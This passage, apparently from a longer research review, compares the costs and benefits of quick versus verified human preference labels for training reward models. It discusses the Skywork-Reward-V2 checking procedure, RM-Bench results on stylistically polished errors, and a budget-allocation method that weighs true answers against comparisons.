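The researchers emphasise a gap of eight to nine points between their full method and AI labelling alone when both use reversed pairs. Without reversed pairs, the gap is just under five points, which is still large compared with the two points gained with the original labels.

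A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the checking procedure. The same raters judged three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the AI-written description and guidance, and to 74.2 when they used the full procedure, including search and AI tools.

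This is unusually direct evidence that checking before rating can train a better reward model. The three sets of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, which could account for the 0.4-point gain from unaided rating but not the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the raters' own checking from that of the AI assistance, and the team doesn't report how long each condition took. The unaided raters could presumably have judged more pairs for the same money.

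People without AI tools chose the same answer as the verified label on 81% of objective pairs. If the verified labels were always right and the other 19% were random errors, one verified label would be worth about 2.6 unaided ones. Verified labels would then be the better value if each cost less than 2.6 times as much as an unaided label. That figure would be higher if unaided raters tended to make the same mistakes, and lower if some verified labels were wrong.

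RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, comes close to measuring resistance to convincing errors. It uses pairs of very similar answers, one of which may contain an error as small as a single wrong word. In the hardest version, the worse answer has the better style. A model that guessed would choose correctly half the time.

| Reward model | Correct when styles match | Correct when the worse answer has the better style |
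|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier 8B model | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM 70B, the best earlier open model on average | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The earlier models did little better than chance on polished errors, and the new ones did much better. But the new models had far more training data as well as better-checked data, so verification can't explain all of the improvement. The underlying model also matters a lot, since the last two rows used the same data and still differ by 16 points.

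The researchers also trained chat models with the new reward models. On four tests of general chat ability, a Llama model averaged 40.9 when trained with the new 8B reward model and 34.4 when trained with a larger, older one. They didn't measure whether people approved more or fewer of the chat model's wrong answers.

For developers with less money, Liu and colleagues sketch a $50,000 budget in which half pays for 50,000 human-verified pairs at $0.50 each. The other half is meant to cover 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and automatic filtering of several million more pairs. The AI labels alone would use up that half, so a developer would have to buy fewer of them to pay for the filtering.

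### Paying for answers or for comparisons

An expert can work out the true answer to a question or, usually in less time, say which of two AI answers is closer to it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between these two kinds of label. The method starts with a small set of items that have true answers, estimates how much each kind of label would reduce the remaining uncertainty, and chooses the mix that reduces it most within the budget.

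Whether to buy comparisons depends on how much they cost and how much they reduce uncertainty, relative to true answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a true answer would reduce uncertainty by 10 units beyond what the AI answers already provide, and a comparison would reduce it by 4. The best mix then includes some comparisons whenever a true answer costs more than 2.5 times as much as a comparison. The method can also choose which items should get a true answer.

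Comparisons can't replace true answers entirely. Dong and colleagues proved that uncertainty grows without limit as the share of true answers approaches zero, unless comparisons contain all the useful information that true answers do. For example, if both AI answers are wrong, learning which is closer to the truth doesn't reveal the correct answer.

One test of the method estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests. People had scored the requests for politeness, and two AI models guessed those scores. For the same budget, the method gave more precise estimates than spending everything on human scores.

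This work is of limited use to a developer of reward models because it estimates a single statistic, whereas a reward model has to score all kinds of new answers. It also treats every comparison as correct, and in the politeness test the researchers derived the comparisons from the true scores. The rule would fail if raters fell for a convincing wrong answer, because it would count their comparisons as useful information.

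### Choosing what to buy

Whether quick or verified labels are the better choice can depend on the kind of item. At the earlier example's pace of 3 minutes for a quick rating and 10 for a checked one, a verified label takes 3.3 times as long. On ordinary pairs, quick raters make random mistakes 25% of the time. If checking cuts this to 10%, a verified label carries (0.8/0.5)², or about 2.6, times as much information, so quick labels provide more information per hour of rating. If checking cuts mistakes to 2%, the ratio rises to about 3.7 and verified labels provide more. A developer therefore needs to know how often careful raters are wrong, and disagreements among experts suggest that even careful raters' error rate may not be small.

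Quick labels aren't worth having, even for free, on pairs where most quick raters prefer the wrong answer. The developer should spend the money on verified labels for those pairs, and remove the quick labels or give them much less weight. Careful raters can find such pairs by re-judging a random sample of the quickly labeled pairs, including those on which the quick raters all agreed.

None of these studies compared the two strategies on justifications at equal cost. An experiment to do so would start with right and wrong justifications, including some wrong ones polished enough to fool most quick raters. One group of raters would spend a fixed number of paid hours making quick judgements, and another would spend the same number of hours checking fewer items. The researchers would train identical reward models on each set of labels and on a mixture of the two, then count how often each model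 scored a convincing wrong justification above a plainly written right one. Liu and colleagues' test with the same raters already has much of this design, but it would need equal rater time in each condition and a final test built from justifications.
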